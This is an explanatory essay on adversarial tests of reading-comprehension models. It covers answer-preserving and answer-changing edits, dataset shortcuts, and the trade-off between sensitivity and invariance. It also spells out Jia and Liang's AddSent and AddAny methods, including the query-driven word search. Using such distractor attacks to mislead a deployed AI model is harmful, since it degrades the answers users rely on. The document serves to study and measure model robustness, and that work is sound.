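# Adversarial tests of reading-comprehension models: edits that keep the answer, edits that change it, and what each shows about shortcuts

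## Reading-comprehension tests, shortcuts and the two kinds of edit

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions from a given passage. Researchers use it to test whether a model understands language, much as schools use comprehension exercises to test pupils. Correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a pupil, because a model can reach them by rules that don't require understanding the passage, such as returning the only date in it whenever the question begins with "when". Adversarial tests are designed to detect such rules. A test designer edits the passage or question in an example and checks whether the model's answer changes when the correct answer changes and stays the same otherwise.

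### The task and how answers are scored

Each example has a passage *p*, a question *q* and a gold answer *a*, the answer that counts as correct. Jia and Liang (2017) write this as a triple (*p*, *q*, *a*) in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. A model is a function *f* that takes *p* and *q* and returns an answer. In one example from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, *p* is a paragraph about rain and snow, *q* is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and *a* is "gravity".

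Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* by paying crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight each answer in the paragraph. The dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs. Each answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the passage, so a model only has to predict where it begins and ends.

Multiple-choice tests supply the candidate answers instead. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, and models are scored on accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. Random guessing gives 25%. The right option need not appear in the passage, and a wrong one may closely match its wording. In one passage, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot pay the postage. The question is why she handed it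 back, and one wrong option repeats her excuse almost word for word. The right option is that she already knew the letter's message from signs her fiancé had put on the envelope.

In the original SQuAD, every question has an answer somewhere in the passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, thought this guarantee was partly responsible for shortcuts, since a model can pick whichever span looks most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. Their SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these so that the passage still contained something of the right type, such as a company name for a question that asks for a company. On these questions, a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for any other reply. Nearly half the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains gets 48.9 points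 out of 100.

Large language models usually reply in free text. Some older datasets also asked for free-form answers. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) scored those answers with Rouge-L, which measures how closely a reply matches the wording of a reference answer. Answers that are spans of the passage are easier to grade, which was one reason SQuAD used them.

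Two scores are standard for spans. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the model's answer is identical to the gold answer and 0 otherwise, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the gold answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Without the article the gold answer has four words. The model's answer has two, and both are in the gold answer. Precision, the share of the model's words that the gold answer contains, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of the gold answer's words that the model returned, is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

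F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

EM is 0, although few people would call the answer wrong. This mismatch actually occurred between human annotators. To allow for such differences, SQuAD's evaluation questions each have several gold answers, and the model gets its best score against any of them. This helps less with free text. If a language model replies "The cause is gravity" and the gold answer is "gravity", EM is 0 and F1 is 0.5. Either score can therefore fall after an edit because the model phrased its answer differently, even if the answer is still correct.

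Models quickly caught up with people on these measures. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best system passed the human F1 score of about 91.2 on the original SQuAD in September 2018, and the human F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019, ten months after the first results on that dataset.

### Why a random split hides shortcuts

Those scores come from the usual way of testing a model, which is to divide a dataset at random, train the model on the larger part and score it on a part it has not seen. SQuAD's builders divided it by article, with 80% for training, 10% for development (a public set on which researchers try out their models) and 10% for the final test. The division stops a model from succeeding by memorising the answers to particular questions, but not from exploiting regularities that run through the whole dataset. If a rule happens to give the right answer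 to 70% of the questions, it will do so for about 70% of any large random sample of them, so a model that learned the rule in training will also score well with it on the test.

A shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on a dataset without the reading that the dataset's builders meant to test. In *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) similarly define shortcuts as correlations in the data that let a model do well without all the intended knowledge.

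The position of the answer in the passage is a shortcut whose effect can be measured. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found the answer in the first sentence for 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions (32%) and 3,637 of its 10,570 development questions (34%). The proportions are similar, as expected from a random split. They then trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on only the first-sentence questions. It reached an F1 of 85.81 on development questions of the same kind and 12.12 on all the others. If SQuAD had contained only first-sentence questions, a random split would have given a test score of about 86 and would not have revealed that the model fails on most other questions.

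BERT showed no visible bias toward the first sentence when Ko and colleagues trained it on the full training set. It scored 88.68 on questions with answers in the first sentence and 88.61 on the rest, even though a third of the training answers were in the first sentence. Counting regularities in a dataset shows which shortcuts would work, but finding out whether a given model uses them requires a further test.

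### Three shortcuts for span answers

Three such rules are well documented, and Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, turned each into a mechanical check that sorts a dataset into questions the rule can solve and questions it cannot. (Of the three, their models learned answer position most readily.)

- Answer position: take the answer from the first sentence. The paragraph about precipitation opens with a sentence that ends in "gravity", so the rule leads to the right sentence before the model has looked at the question.
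- Word matching: take the answer from the sentence that shares most words with the question. "What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called?" leads straight to "The Rankine cycle is sometimes referred to as a practical Carnot cycle."
- Type matching: take the only phrase of the right type. "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" needs a date, and the passage contains one date, November 2014.

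In SQuAD, a model can often find the sentence that contains the answer by matching words with the question. Sugawara and colleagues found that for 76.3% of development questions, the answer lies in the sentence most similar to the question, in passages that average about five sentences. BiDAF, a neural network that was among the best systems of its day, had an F1 of 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. The gap is consistent with word matching, but the other questions may be harder for any reader, and 66.4 is too high for a model that only matched words. In the same study, BiDAF still got an F1 of at least 50 on 22.4% of the questions when it was given only their first two words. This suggests that for about a fifth of the dataset, the type of the answer and a few familiar patterns around it are enough.

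The rules also work in combination. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage contains three date ranges, so type matching alone leaves three candidates, but only "1688-1692" is right next to the name of the church. They checked the output of their own system, FastQA, by hand and found that choosing an answer of the right type near the question's words accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 errors. The errors are the better evidence, since a careful reader would also have given the 44 correct answers. When asked which religion the Yuan discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA returned "Tibetan", from the phrase "Tibetan Buddhism", but the gold answer is "Taoism". The samples are small and the system is from 2017, but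 errors of this kind are hard to explain if the model understood the sentence.

Word matching helps less on multiple-choice questions. Lai and colleagues found that 15.8% of RACE questions match a span of the passage word for word, compared with 39.8% of SQuAD questions. But multiple-choice questions have regularities of their own. Shinoda and colleagues tested models on words that appear unusually often in correct options, and on the overlap between an option and the text.

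The Sony question shows why a correct answer alone reveals little about how a model found it. "November 2014" is in the first sentence, that sentence shares most words with the question, and the passage has no other date. A model could therefore reach the gold answer by following any of the three rules or by reading the passage. To tell which method a model used, a designer has to change the example so that the methods no longer all give the same answer.

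### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

An edit turns (*p*, *q*, *a*) into a triple (*p*′, *q*′, *a*′). It is label-preserving if the gold answer stays the same, and label-changing if the gold answer changes or no answer exists any more. "Label" is the general machine-learning word for the correct output.

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) use a passage in which the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. The question is "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" Rewording this as "What new name did Fort Caroline get after the Spanish attack?" keeps the correct answer, San Mateo. If "Fort Caroline" in the original question is replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer", the passage no longer answers it. A BERT model that had answered the original question correctly also answered "San Mateo"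 to the question about Oppenheimer.

Either kind of edit can be made to the passage instead, and the size of the edit does not determine which kind it is. Faint noise does not change what a photograph shows, but one new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Designers can therefore misjudge an edit. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) point out that "race" and "competition" are synonyms, yet swapping them in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning. Conversely, replacing a word with its antonym can leave the answer unchanged if the word has no bearing on it. An edit is valid only if a careful human reader would accept the new example's gold answer. Jia and Liang made this a basic requirement of any such test, because a model that disagrees with a wrong gold answer has made no mistake.

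Most early work used edits that keep the answer. The survey by Ho and colleagues lists eleven such methods for reading comprehension and four that change the answer.

For an example that the model answered correctly before the edit, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold answer should stay (label-preserving edit)** | Correct | Oversensitivity |
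| **Gold answer should change (label-changing edit)** | Overstability | Correct only if the new answer is the new gold answer |

In the notation of Chen and colleagues, *x* is the original input, *x*′ the edited one, and *O* an oracle that always returns the gold answer. A model is oversensitive when *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*), and overstable in the table's sense when *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*). The condition that the model was right before the edit matters because otherwise a changed answer may be an improvement. In the bottom right cell, a changed answer can still be wrong. Some tests check only whether the answer changes. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, changed "install" to "uninstall" in requests to a technical-support system and counted an unchanged response as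 a failure, whether or not a proper response to the new request existed.

The literature has several names for each failure. Niu and Bansal test for over-sensitivity with "Should-Not-Change" edits and for over-stability with "Should-Change" edits. Chen and colleagues call an input that exposes oversensitivity a fickle adversarial example and one that exposes overstability an obstinate one. Welbl and colleagues call overstability "undersensitivity". In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call the two kinds of example sensitivity-based and invariance-based, and they call a model that fails on the second kind excessively invariant.

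Researchers use different names for the error in one well-known test, in which Jia and Liang added to the passage a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but does not answer it. The gold answer stays the same and the fooled model changes its own, so this is oversensitivity by the table's definition, and Welbl and colleagues class it that way. Jia and Liang called it overstability because the model treats a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 as if it were about Tesla moving there in 1880. In this wider sense, overstability means treating texts with different meanings as the same, whether or not the model keeps its old answer. The table records what happened to the answer, not why, so the top right cell can include models that missed a difference in meaning as well as models that reacted to a difference irrelevant to meaning.

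## Why the two kinds of edit detect different failures

A model that answered every original question correctly and never changed its answers would still be right after every edit that keeps the correct answer, but wrong after every edit that changes it. A test that uses only one kind of edit can therefore miss a failure that the other kind would expose. It is harder to tell which shortcut an edit exposes, because the kinds of edit do not correspond one to one with the kinds of failure.

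### The definitions in full

Tramèr and colleagues start from an input *x* that the model *f* labels correctly, so that *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*), the oracle's answer. They call an altered input *x*′ a sensitivity adversarial example if

- *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), and
- ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

They call it an invariance adversarial example if

- *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*),
- *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*) and *O*(*x*′) ≠ ⊥, and
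- ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the two inputs, ε is the largest distance allowed, and ⊥ is the label for inputs that nobody could label, such as a scribble in a test on handwritten digits. Without the limit ε, any input of another class that the model mistook for *x*'s class would satisfy the second definition.

The first definition assumes that every input within ε of *x* has the same label as *x*, rather than requiring *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*). This assumption is often false.

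Chen and colleagues adapted the definitions to text by replacing the distance limit with a list of permitted edits. Tests for oversensitivity allow any synonym swaps in *x*, while tests for overstability allow one word to be replaced with its antonym. The definitions also require the gold answer to stay the same after synonym swaps and to change after an antonym swap. The permitted edits make this likely but do not guarantee it.

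In reading comprehension, *x* is the pair (*p*, *q*) and the label is the answer. "No answer" has to count as an ordinary label, because a careful reader can tell that a passage does not answer a question. That leaves ⊥ for questions that make no sense, which some tests also use. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes a test that drops words from a question and tracks the model's accuracy. A question reduced to a few stray words has no gold answer, so neither definition covers it. But if the model still returns the old answer, its answer did not depend on the missing words.

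The claim about the model that never changes its answer follows from the definitions. Suppose *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*), and *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every edit. If the edit preserves the label, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*) = *O*(*x*′), so the model's answer is correct. If the edit changes the label, then *f*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*) ≠ *O*(*x*′), so it is wrong.

Niu and Bansal tested DynoNet, a dialogue system for a task in which two programs, each with a private list of entries, exchange messages to find the one entry that both lists contain. Paraphrases, grammar errors and other edits that had disrupted their technical-support systems had no effect on DynoNet. If they had tested only label-preserving edits, it would have looked robust. They then replaced the words of the messages with random ones, and concluded that DynoNet used only the entity names in the messages.

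Results from current language models show why a test needs both versions of a text. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models the same questions with a text that contained the answer and with one whose key information had been altered so that the right response was to abstain. Qwen3.6-27B, in thinking mode, wrongly abstained on only 2% of the sufficient texts but answered 57% of the insufficient ones. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had the opposite bias, wrongly abstaining on 48% of the sufficient texts and answering 12% of the insufficient ones. Testing on only one version would make one of these models look good and the other poor, yet both made the right decision on both versions for the same share of questions, 41.7%. The best of the 39 models, Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode, did so for 74.7%.

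The sufficient texts in that study are originals, not label-preserving edits. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, has separate subsets for oversensitivity and overstability. Its baseline models changed their answers 16% to 22% of the time when questions were reworded, and they also scored well below normal on the overstability subset.

### Four simple readers and five edits

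An invented example shows which shortcuts each edit can expose. The passage is "Mara Lind opened a hospital in Oslo in 1921. It closed in 1950." The question is "Who founded the Oslo clinic in 1921?" The gold answer is Mara Lind, although the passage and the question describe the event in different words.

Four programs answer the question, each by a single rule. The first three use the shortcuts for span answers described earlier:

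- The word matcher returns the person named in the sentence that shares most words with the question.
- The type matcher returns any person's name in the passage. If there are several, it picks one at random.
- The first-sentence reader returns the person named in the first sentence.
- The memory reader ignores the passage. It learned in training that Mara Lind founded the Oslo clinic and that Tom Hale founded the Bergen clinic.

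All four answer the original question correctly. The first edit rewords it as "Who set up the Oslo clinic in 1921?" The second adds the distractor "Tom Hale founded the Bergen clinic in 1921" to the end of the passage, and the third adds it to the beginning. The fourth changes "Oslo" in the question to "Bergen", so the passage no longer answers it. The fifth changes "Mara Lind" in the passage to "Ida Voss".

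| Edit | Gold answer | Word matcher | Type matcher | First-sentence reader | Memory reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question reworded | Mara Lind | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Distractor at the end | Mara Lind | Fails: Tom Hale | Fails half the time | Passes | Passes |
| Distractor at the beginning | Mara Lind | Fails: Tom Hale | Fails half the time | Fails: Tom Hale | Passes |
| City changed in question | No answer | Fails: Mara Lind | Fails: Mara Lind | Fails: Mara Lind | Fails: Tom Hale |
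| Name changed in passage | Ida Voss | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails: Mara Lind |

The word matcher still passes when the name in the passage is changed, because the words "Oslo", "in" and "1921" lead it to the first sentence, which contains the new name. The type matcher and the first-sentence reader also pass, because their rules still lead them to that name. A model that does well on this edit has taken its answer from the passage, but it may have used any of the three rules to find it.

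The memory reader passes every label-preserving edit in the table, assuming it recognises the reworded question. Nothing added to the passage changes its answer, so no distractor can expose it, however misleading. Zhang and colleagues measure a similar behaviour, which they call leakage, by testing how often a model gives the original answer to a text that no longer supports it. They attribute part of the unsupported answering in their results to leakage.

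Changing the city in the question catches all four, so a failure on this edit does not identify the shortcut. A real model fails a similar edit in an example from *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), where it gives its old answer even though swapping "America" for "Canada" has made the question unanswerable. The memory reader fails differently, by changing its answer to Tom Hale, which it learned in training but which the passage does not support. A test that only checked whether the answer had changed would count this as a pass. If the memory reader had learned nothing about Bergen, it might abstain and get full marks without using the passage.

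The two distractor rows differ only for the first-sentence reader. Jia and Liang put their distractors at the end of the passage and describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary, but the placement determines whether the test can detect a position shortcut. None of the readers fail on the rewording. The word matcher would fail only if the new wording shared more words with a sentence that names someone else than with the sentence that holds the answer, and this passage has no such sentence.

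No single row separates all four readers, but their columns all differ, so running all five edits would tell them apart. A real model, however, may match words on some questions and use its memory on others, in which case its scores will be a mixture of several columns.

### Why a distractor can expose overstability

When the word matcher picks the distractor, the error counts as oversensitivity, but its cause is what Jia and Liang called overstability. The matcher treats a sentence about Bergen as if it were about Oslo. It picks the distractor because that sentence shares five words with the question ("founded", "the", "clinic", "in" and "1921"), while the sentence with the answer shares three, and the matcher gives "Oslo", the one word that matters, no more weight than "the".

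Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, distinguish whether an edit preserves the label from whether it preserves the meaning of the text. Rewording preserves both, but a distractor preserves only the label, because it adds a fact to the passage, here the one about Bergen.

Logic puzzles are a similar case. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, reversed statements such as "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" in puzzles where this happened not to change the answer. The model has to reach the same answer by new reasoning. On one set of problems, the language model Gemma3-27B scored 81% before the edits and 82% after two of them. The score barely moved because about as many answers switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Only the switches from right to wrong meet the definition of oversensitivity.

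Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) explain formally in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* why one mistake can be described in two ways. Oversensitivity and overstability are properties of a pair of inputs, so the same wrong answer can be either, depending on the other input in the pair. Let *x*′ be the passage with the distractor at the end. The gold answer is Mara Lind, but the word matcher returns Tom Hale.

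- Compare *x*′ with the original passage, *x*₁. The gold answer is the same in both, and the word matcher's answer has changed from Mara Lind to Tom Hale. It is oversensitive.
- Compare *x*′ with a passage *x*₂ in which the two cities are the other way round: "Mara Lind opened a hospital in Bergen in 1921. It closed in 1950. Tom Hale founded the Oslo clinic in 1921." The gold answer for *x*₂ is Tom Hale, and the word matcher gets it right. Swapping the cities turns *x*₂ into *x*′ and changes the gold answer to Mara Lind, but the word matcher still returns Tom Hale. It is overstable.

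The second comparison explains more about the word matcher, because it isolates the words that the rule fails to use. It is less helpful for the first-sentence reader. That reader also returns Tom Hale when the distractor comes first, and one could construct an *x*₂ for it too, but it never compares the sentences. It fails because the answer has moved to the second sentence. A single wrong answer after a distractor does not show whether the model matched words or just read the first sentence, but moving the distractor to the end would.

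### Why a small edit is not a safe edit

Designers who want thousands of label-preserving edits need an automatic rule for which edits are safe. The usual rule is that the edited input must be close to the original by some distance measure. Tramèr and colleagues show why this cannot work in general. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label, and misaligned otherwise.

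The argument is easiest to follow with the question from the example, taking the number of replaced words as the distance and keeping the passage fixed:

1. Let *x* be "Who founded the Oslo clinic in 1921?"
2. Find the nearest question with a different gold answer. Replacing "Oslo" with "Bergen" is enough, so its distance is 1. Tramèr and colleagues write this smallest label-changing distance as ε\*.
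3. Find a question that has the same gold answer but is further away than ε\*. "Who started the Oslo hospital in 1921?" replaces two words.
4. Now train a model to keep its answer for every edit up to some distance ε. If ε is less than 1, the training covers no edits at all, and the model may still fail on the rewording in step 3. If ε is 1 or more, the training also tells the model to answer "Mara Lind" to the question about Bergen.

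No value of ε rules out both problems. A small ε allows the model to be oversensitive but doesn't force it to be, whereas a large ε forces any model that meets the training goal at *x* to be overstable there. The same argument applies to any distance measure, at any input where that measure is misaligned.

A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with such a distance could store one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest stored example. Because the distance is aligned, that label is always right, so this gives a perfect classifier. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it does not.

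In reading comprehension, the classes would be all possible answers, which are too many to store, but the practical lesson is much the same. A program that could always tell whether an edit had changed the answer would nearly be able to answer the questions itself. Designers therefore rely on people to check edits, or work in a domain where a program can compute the answer. Thatikonda and colleagues, for example, edited logic problems in symbolic form and used a solver as *O* to compute the answer to each new version. A language model then translated the edited formulas back into English, and people checked a sample of the translations because the solver's guarantee does not cover the wording.

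### Evidence from images of digits

The clearest experiments on misalignment use MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large amounts of noise.

The designers of one of these models had proved that, for 87% of the test images, it would return the original label as long as no pixel changed in brightness by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within that limit that would make a person see a different digit. Their program took each of 100 images, found the most similar image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the pixels toward it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

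The certified model agreed with the human labels on 63% of the automated images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The first figure is higher because many of the automated edits did not work. People saw a new digit in only 37 of the 100 automated images, compared with 88% of the hand-made ones. A model that never changed its answer would have had the same scores, 100 − 37 = 63% and 100 − 88 = 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees agreement with the old label, which is wrong for the images where people saw a new digit.

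Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison and added a model trained on both kinds of image at once, using noisy images with their old labels and 500 label-changing images labelled by ten people. The two studies used different sets of label-changing images, so scores are comparable only within a study.

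| Study | Training | Accuracy on label-preserving noise | Accuracy on label-changing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Ordinary | 0% | 33% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Against noise | 92% | 0% |
| Rauter and colleagues | Ordinary | 0% | 80% |
| Rauter and colleagues | Against noise | 89% | 58% |
| Rauter and colleagues | On both kinds | 79% | 71% |

In both studies, training against noise made models much better on one test and worse on the other. The 33% and 0% figures come from only about twenty images, the ones where people saw a new digit after an edit within the 0.3 limit. But the direction of the effect was the same for every noise-resistant model that Tramèr and colleagues tried.

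The last row suggests that the trade-off is less severe when the training data include both kinds of example. Human labels supply information about meaning that the distance lacks, and the labels did have to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues further trained an ordinary model on label-changing images, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% with labels assigned by the program that made the images, but only to 95% with human labels.

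A model can ignore changes that people notice at once and still do well on the ordinary test. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simplified dataset. Each input has one feature with a value of +½ or −½, whose sign defines the true label. A second feature has a value of +1 or −1 and, in the tidied data that researchers collect, nearly always has the same sign as the first. Noise of up to 0.99 can flip the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature will therefore be accurate on the dataset and unaffected by the noise, even though it ignores the feature that defines the label. Similarly, in MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well. The second feature is a shortcut in the same sense as in reading comprehension, and relying on it improves the model's score on a label-preserving test.

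### What carries over to text

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found the same mismatch between wording and meaning in pairs of short instructions. The reversal of an instruction shared about 72% of its words with the original, while a faithful restatement in new words shared about 6%. Many programs compare texts by embedding similarity, a score computed from numerical representations of the texts, and this score mostly followed the wording. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum.

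The representations do contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best systems ranked them correctly in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. But a fixed cut-off cannot use this information when overlap varies from pair to pair. The study had only ten pairs per condition.

This matters for test design because many automatic attacks use a similarity score to decide whether an edit is valid. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, describes an attack that changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The score was 0.93, high enough for the attack to treat the sentences as equivalent. The model under test had to say whether the sentence followed from another one about two bearded men sitting side by side. It correctly changed its answer from entailment to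 contradiction. The attack would have recorded this as oversensitivity in the model, when the actual failure was overstability in the similarity checker. Morris found such cases less than half as often as genuine model errors, so they inflate the results of these attacks but do not explain them away. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), which used a different similarity model, human judges agreed on average that edits preserved the meaning at a threshold of 0.98.

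It is harder to guarantee that an edit keeps the label in text than in images. A designer can choose an ε small enough to make image noise harmless, but the smallest possible word replacement still changes a whole word, which can be enough to change the label. Label-changing edits, however, are easier to make in text. The best label-changing digits had to be drawn by hand, whereas Chen and colleagues could automate antonym swaps for tasks in which these usually change the label. Experts can also write small variants of a test example themselves, as they do for contrast sets.

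The forced trade-off also has a narrower scope than misalignment, because it applies only to models trained to keep their answers the same for inputs within a given distance. Chen and colleagues found it in text models trained on synonym swaps. Most reading-comprehension models have had no such training, so if they are overstable, something else must be the cause. Word matching would be enough to produce it.

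Finally, a digit classifier returns one of ten labels, so it is easy to check whether *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*). The check is harder with a language model's free-text replies because the wording can change while the answer stays the same, which is the scoring problem described earlier.

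## Adding a misleading sentence that leaves the answer unchanged

Small edits easily change the meaning of a text, and Jia and Liang made use of this. Their program changes the meaning of the question, rewrites the altered question as a statement with an invented answer, and adds the statement to the end of the passage. This distractor shares many words with the question but is about something else.

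### How AddSent writes a distractor

Jia and Liang called this method AddSent. It has four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Change the question's meaning.** The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with a close neighbour in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie near each other. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", giving "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the example as it was.
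2. **Invent an answer of the same type.** Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and chose one fake answer for each. For a person, it is always "Jeff Dean". The gold answer in this example is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question with the fake answer: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
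4. **Repair and vet the sentence.** Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar independently. Three others then remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the gold answer. This leaves at most five approved sentences.

The program then adds each approved sentence to the passage in turn, runs the model, and counts only the worst of its answers. If no sentence is approved, the program uses the original example instead.

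To check that the edits were valid, Jia and Liang read 100 examples that had fooled an ensemble of BiDAF models (several copies whose predictions are combined). In one, the added sentence conflicted with the gold answer because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammar mistakes, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

### Variants that need less or more access to the model

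AddSent requires the model's answers to a few versions of each passage. AddOneSent instead adds one approved sentence, chosen at random without access to the model, so every model gets the same test.

AddAny needs much more access. It ignores grammar and searches for any ten words that mislead the model. The search starts from ten random words out of the 1,000 most frequent in a standard collection of English texts. It then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1:

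expected F1 = Σ P(*a*′) × F1(*a*′, *a*)

The sum runs over all the model's possible answers *a*′, P(*a*′) is the probability the model assigns to each, and *a* is the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Prague", the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and no other likely answer shares a word with it, the expected F1 is 0.9. If a new word lowers the probability to 0.7, the model still answers "Prague", but the drop in expected F1 shows that the word helped the search. A search based only on the final answer would have no such guidance until that answer changed.

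The search makes up to six passes over the ten positions. After three passes, it adds four new random sequences and works on all five. It stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no word with the gold answer. For a ten-word question, each pass over one sequence takes 10 × 30 = 300 queries, so the whole search can take up to 3 × 300 + 3 × 5 × 300 = 5,400 queries.

The results are gibberish. The procedure doesn't prevent them from contradicting the gold answer, but Jia and Liang found no contradictions in 100 examples that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble.

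AddCommon runs the same search but leaves the question's words out of the candidates. Jia and Liang added it to test whether text could distract a model without using words taken from the question.

| Test | Added text | Access to the model | Mean F1 of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, at random | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Answers to up to five passages | 31.3 |
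| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities, thousands of queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | Answer probabilities, thousands of queries | 6.7 |

### How models and people scored in 2017

The four models in the table are single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of Match-LSTM, another neural network. Jia and Liang tested them on 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. They then ran AddSent on twelve more published models, which they had not used while developing the method. Across all sixteen, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A high original score did little to prevent a large drop. The ReasoNet ensemble had the highest original score, 81.1, but fell to 39.4. The highest score under AddSent was 46.6, from a single Mnemonic Reader that had originally scored 78.5.

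Such a drop is evidence against the models only if people can still answer the questions. Three crowdworkers answered each version of a question, and Jia and Liang took the majority answer. People scored an F1 of 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

Most of the 13-point drop in the human score on AddSent comes from counting only the worst answer across the versions of each question. Suppose a group of three workers has a 7% chance of a mistake on any passage, whatever the added sentence says. If five groups each answer one version of the question, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group is wrong is 1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%. The human score would therefore drop even if all five versions were the original passage. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it has only one version per question. On AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and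 the sixteen models lost an average of 29.

People and models also made different mistakes. When people got an AddSent question wrong after answering it correctly before the edit, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four main models.

### Did the models match words?

The 96.6% figure shows that the added sentence attracted the models rather than just confusing them. It does not show why, because an AddSent distractor both shares many of the question's words and contains an answer of the right type. Two patterns in the BiDAF ensemble's results help to separate these possible causes.

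The ensemble resisted the distractor more often when the question shared a run of four words with the original passage. Among questions it had answered exactly right before the edit, 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures had such a run. It also did better on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures.

Word matching predicts both patterns. If the true sentence repeats a long stretch of the question, it can outscore a distractor in which AddSent has changed some of the question's words. Question length matters because AddSent always changes at least one word, which may remove most of the distractor's overlap with a short question but leaves many shared words in a long one. Type matching and a preference for the last sentence predict neither pattern, because AddSent always gives the fake answer the right type and always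 puts the distractor last.

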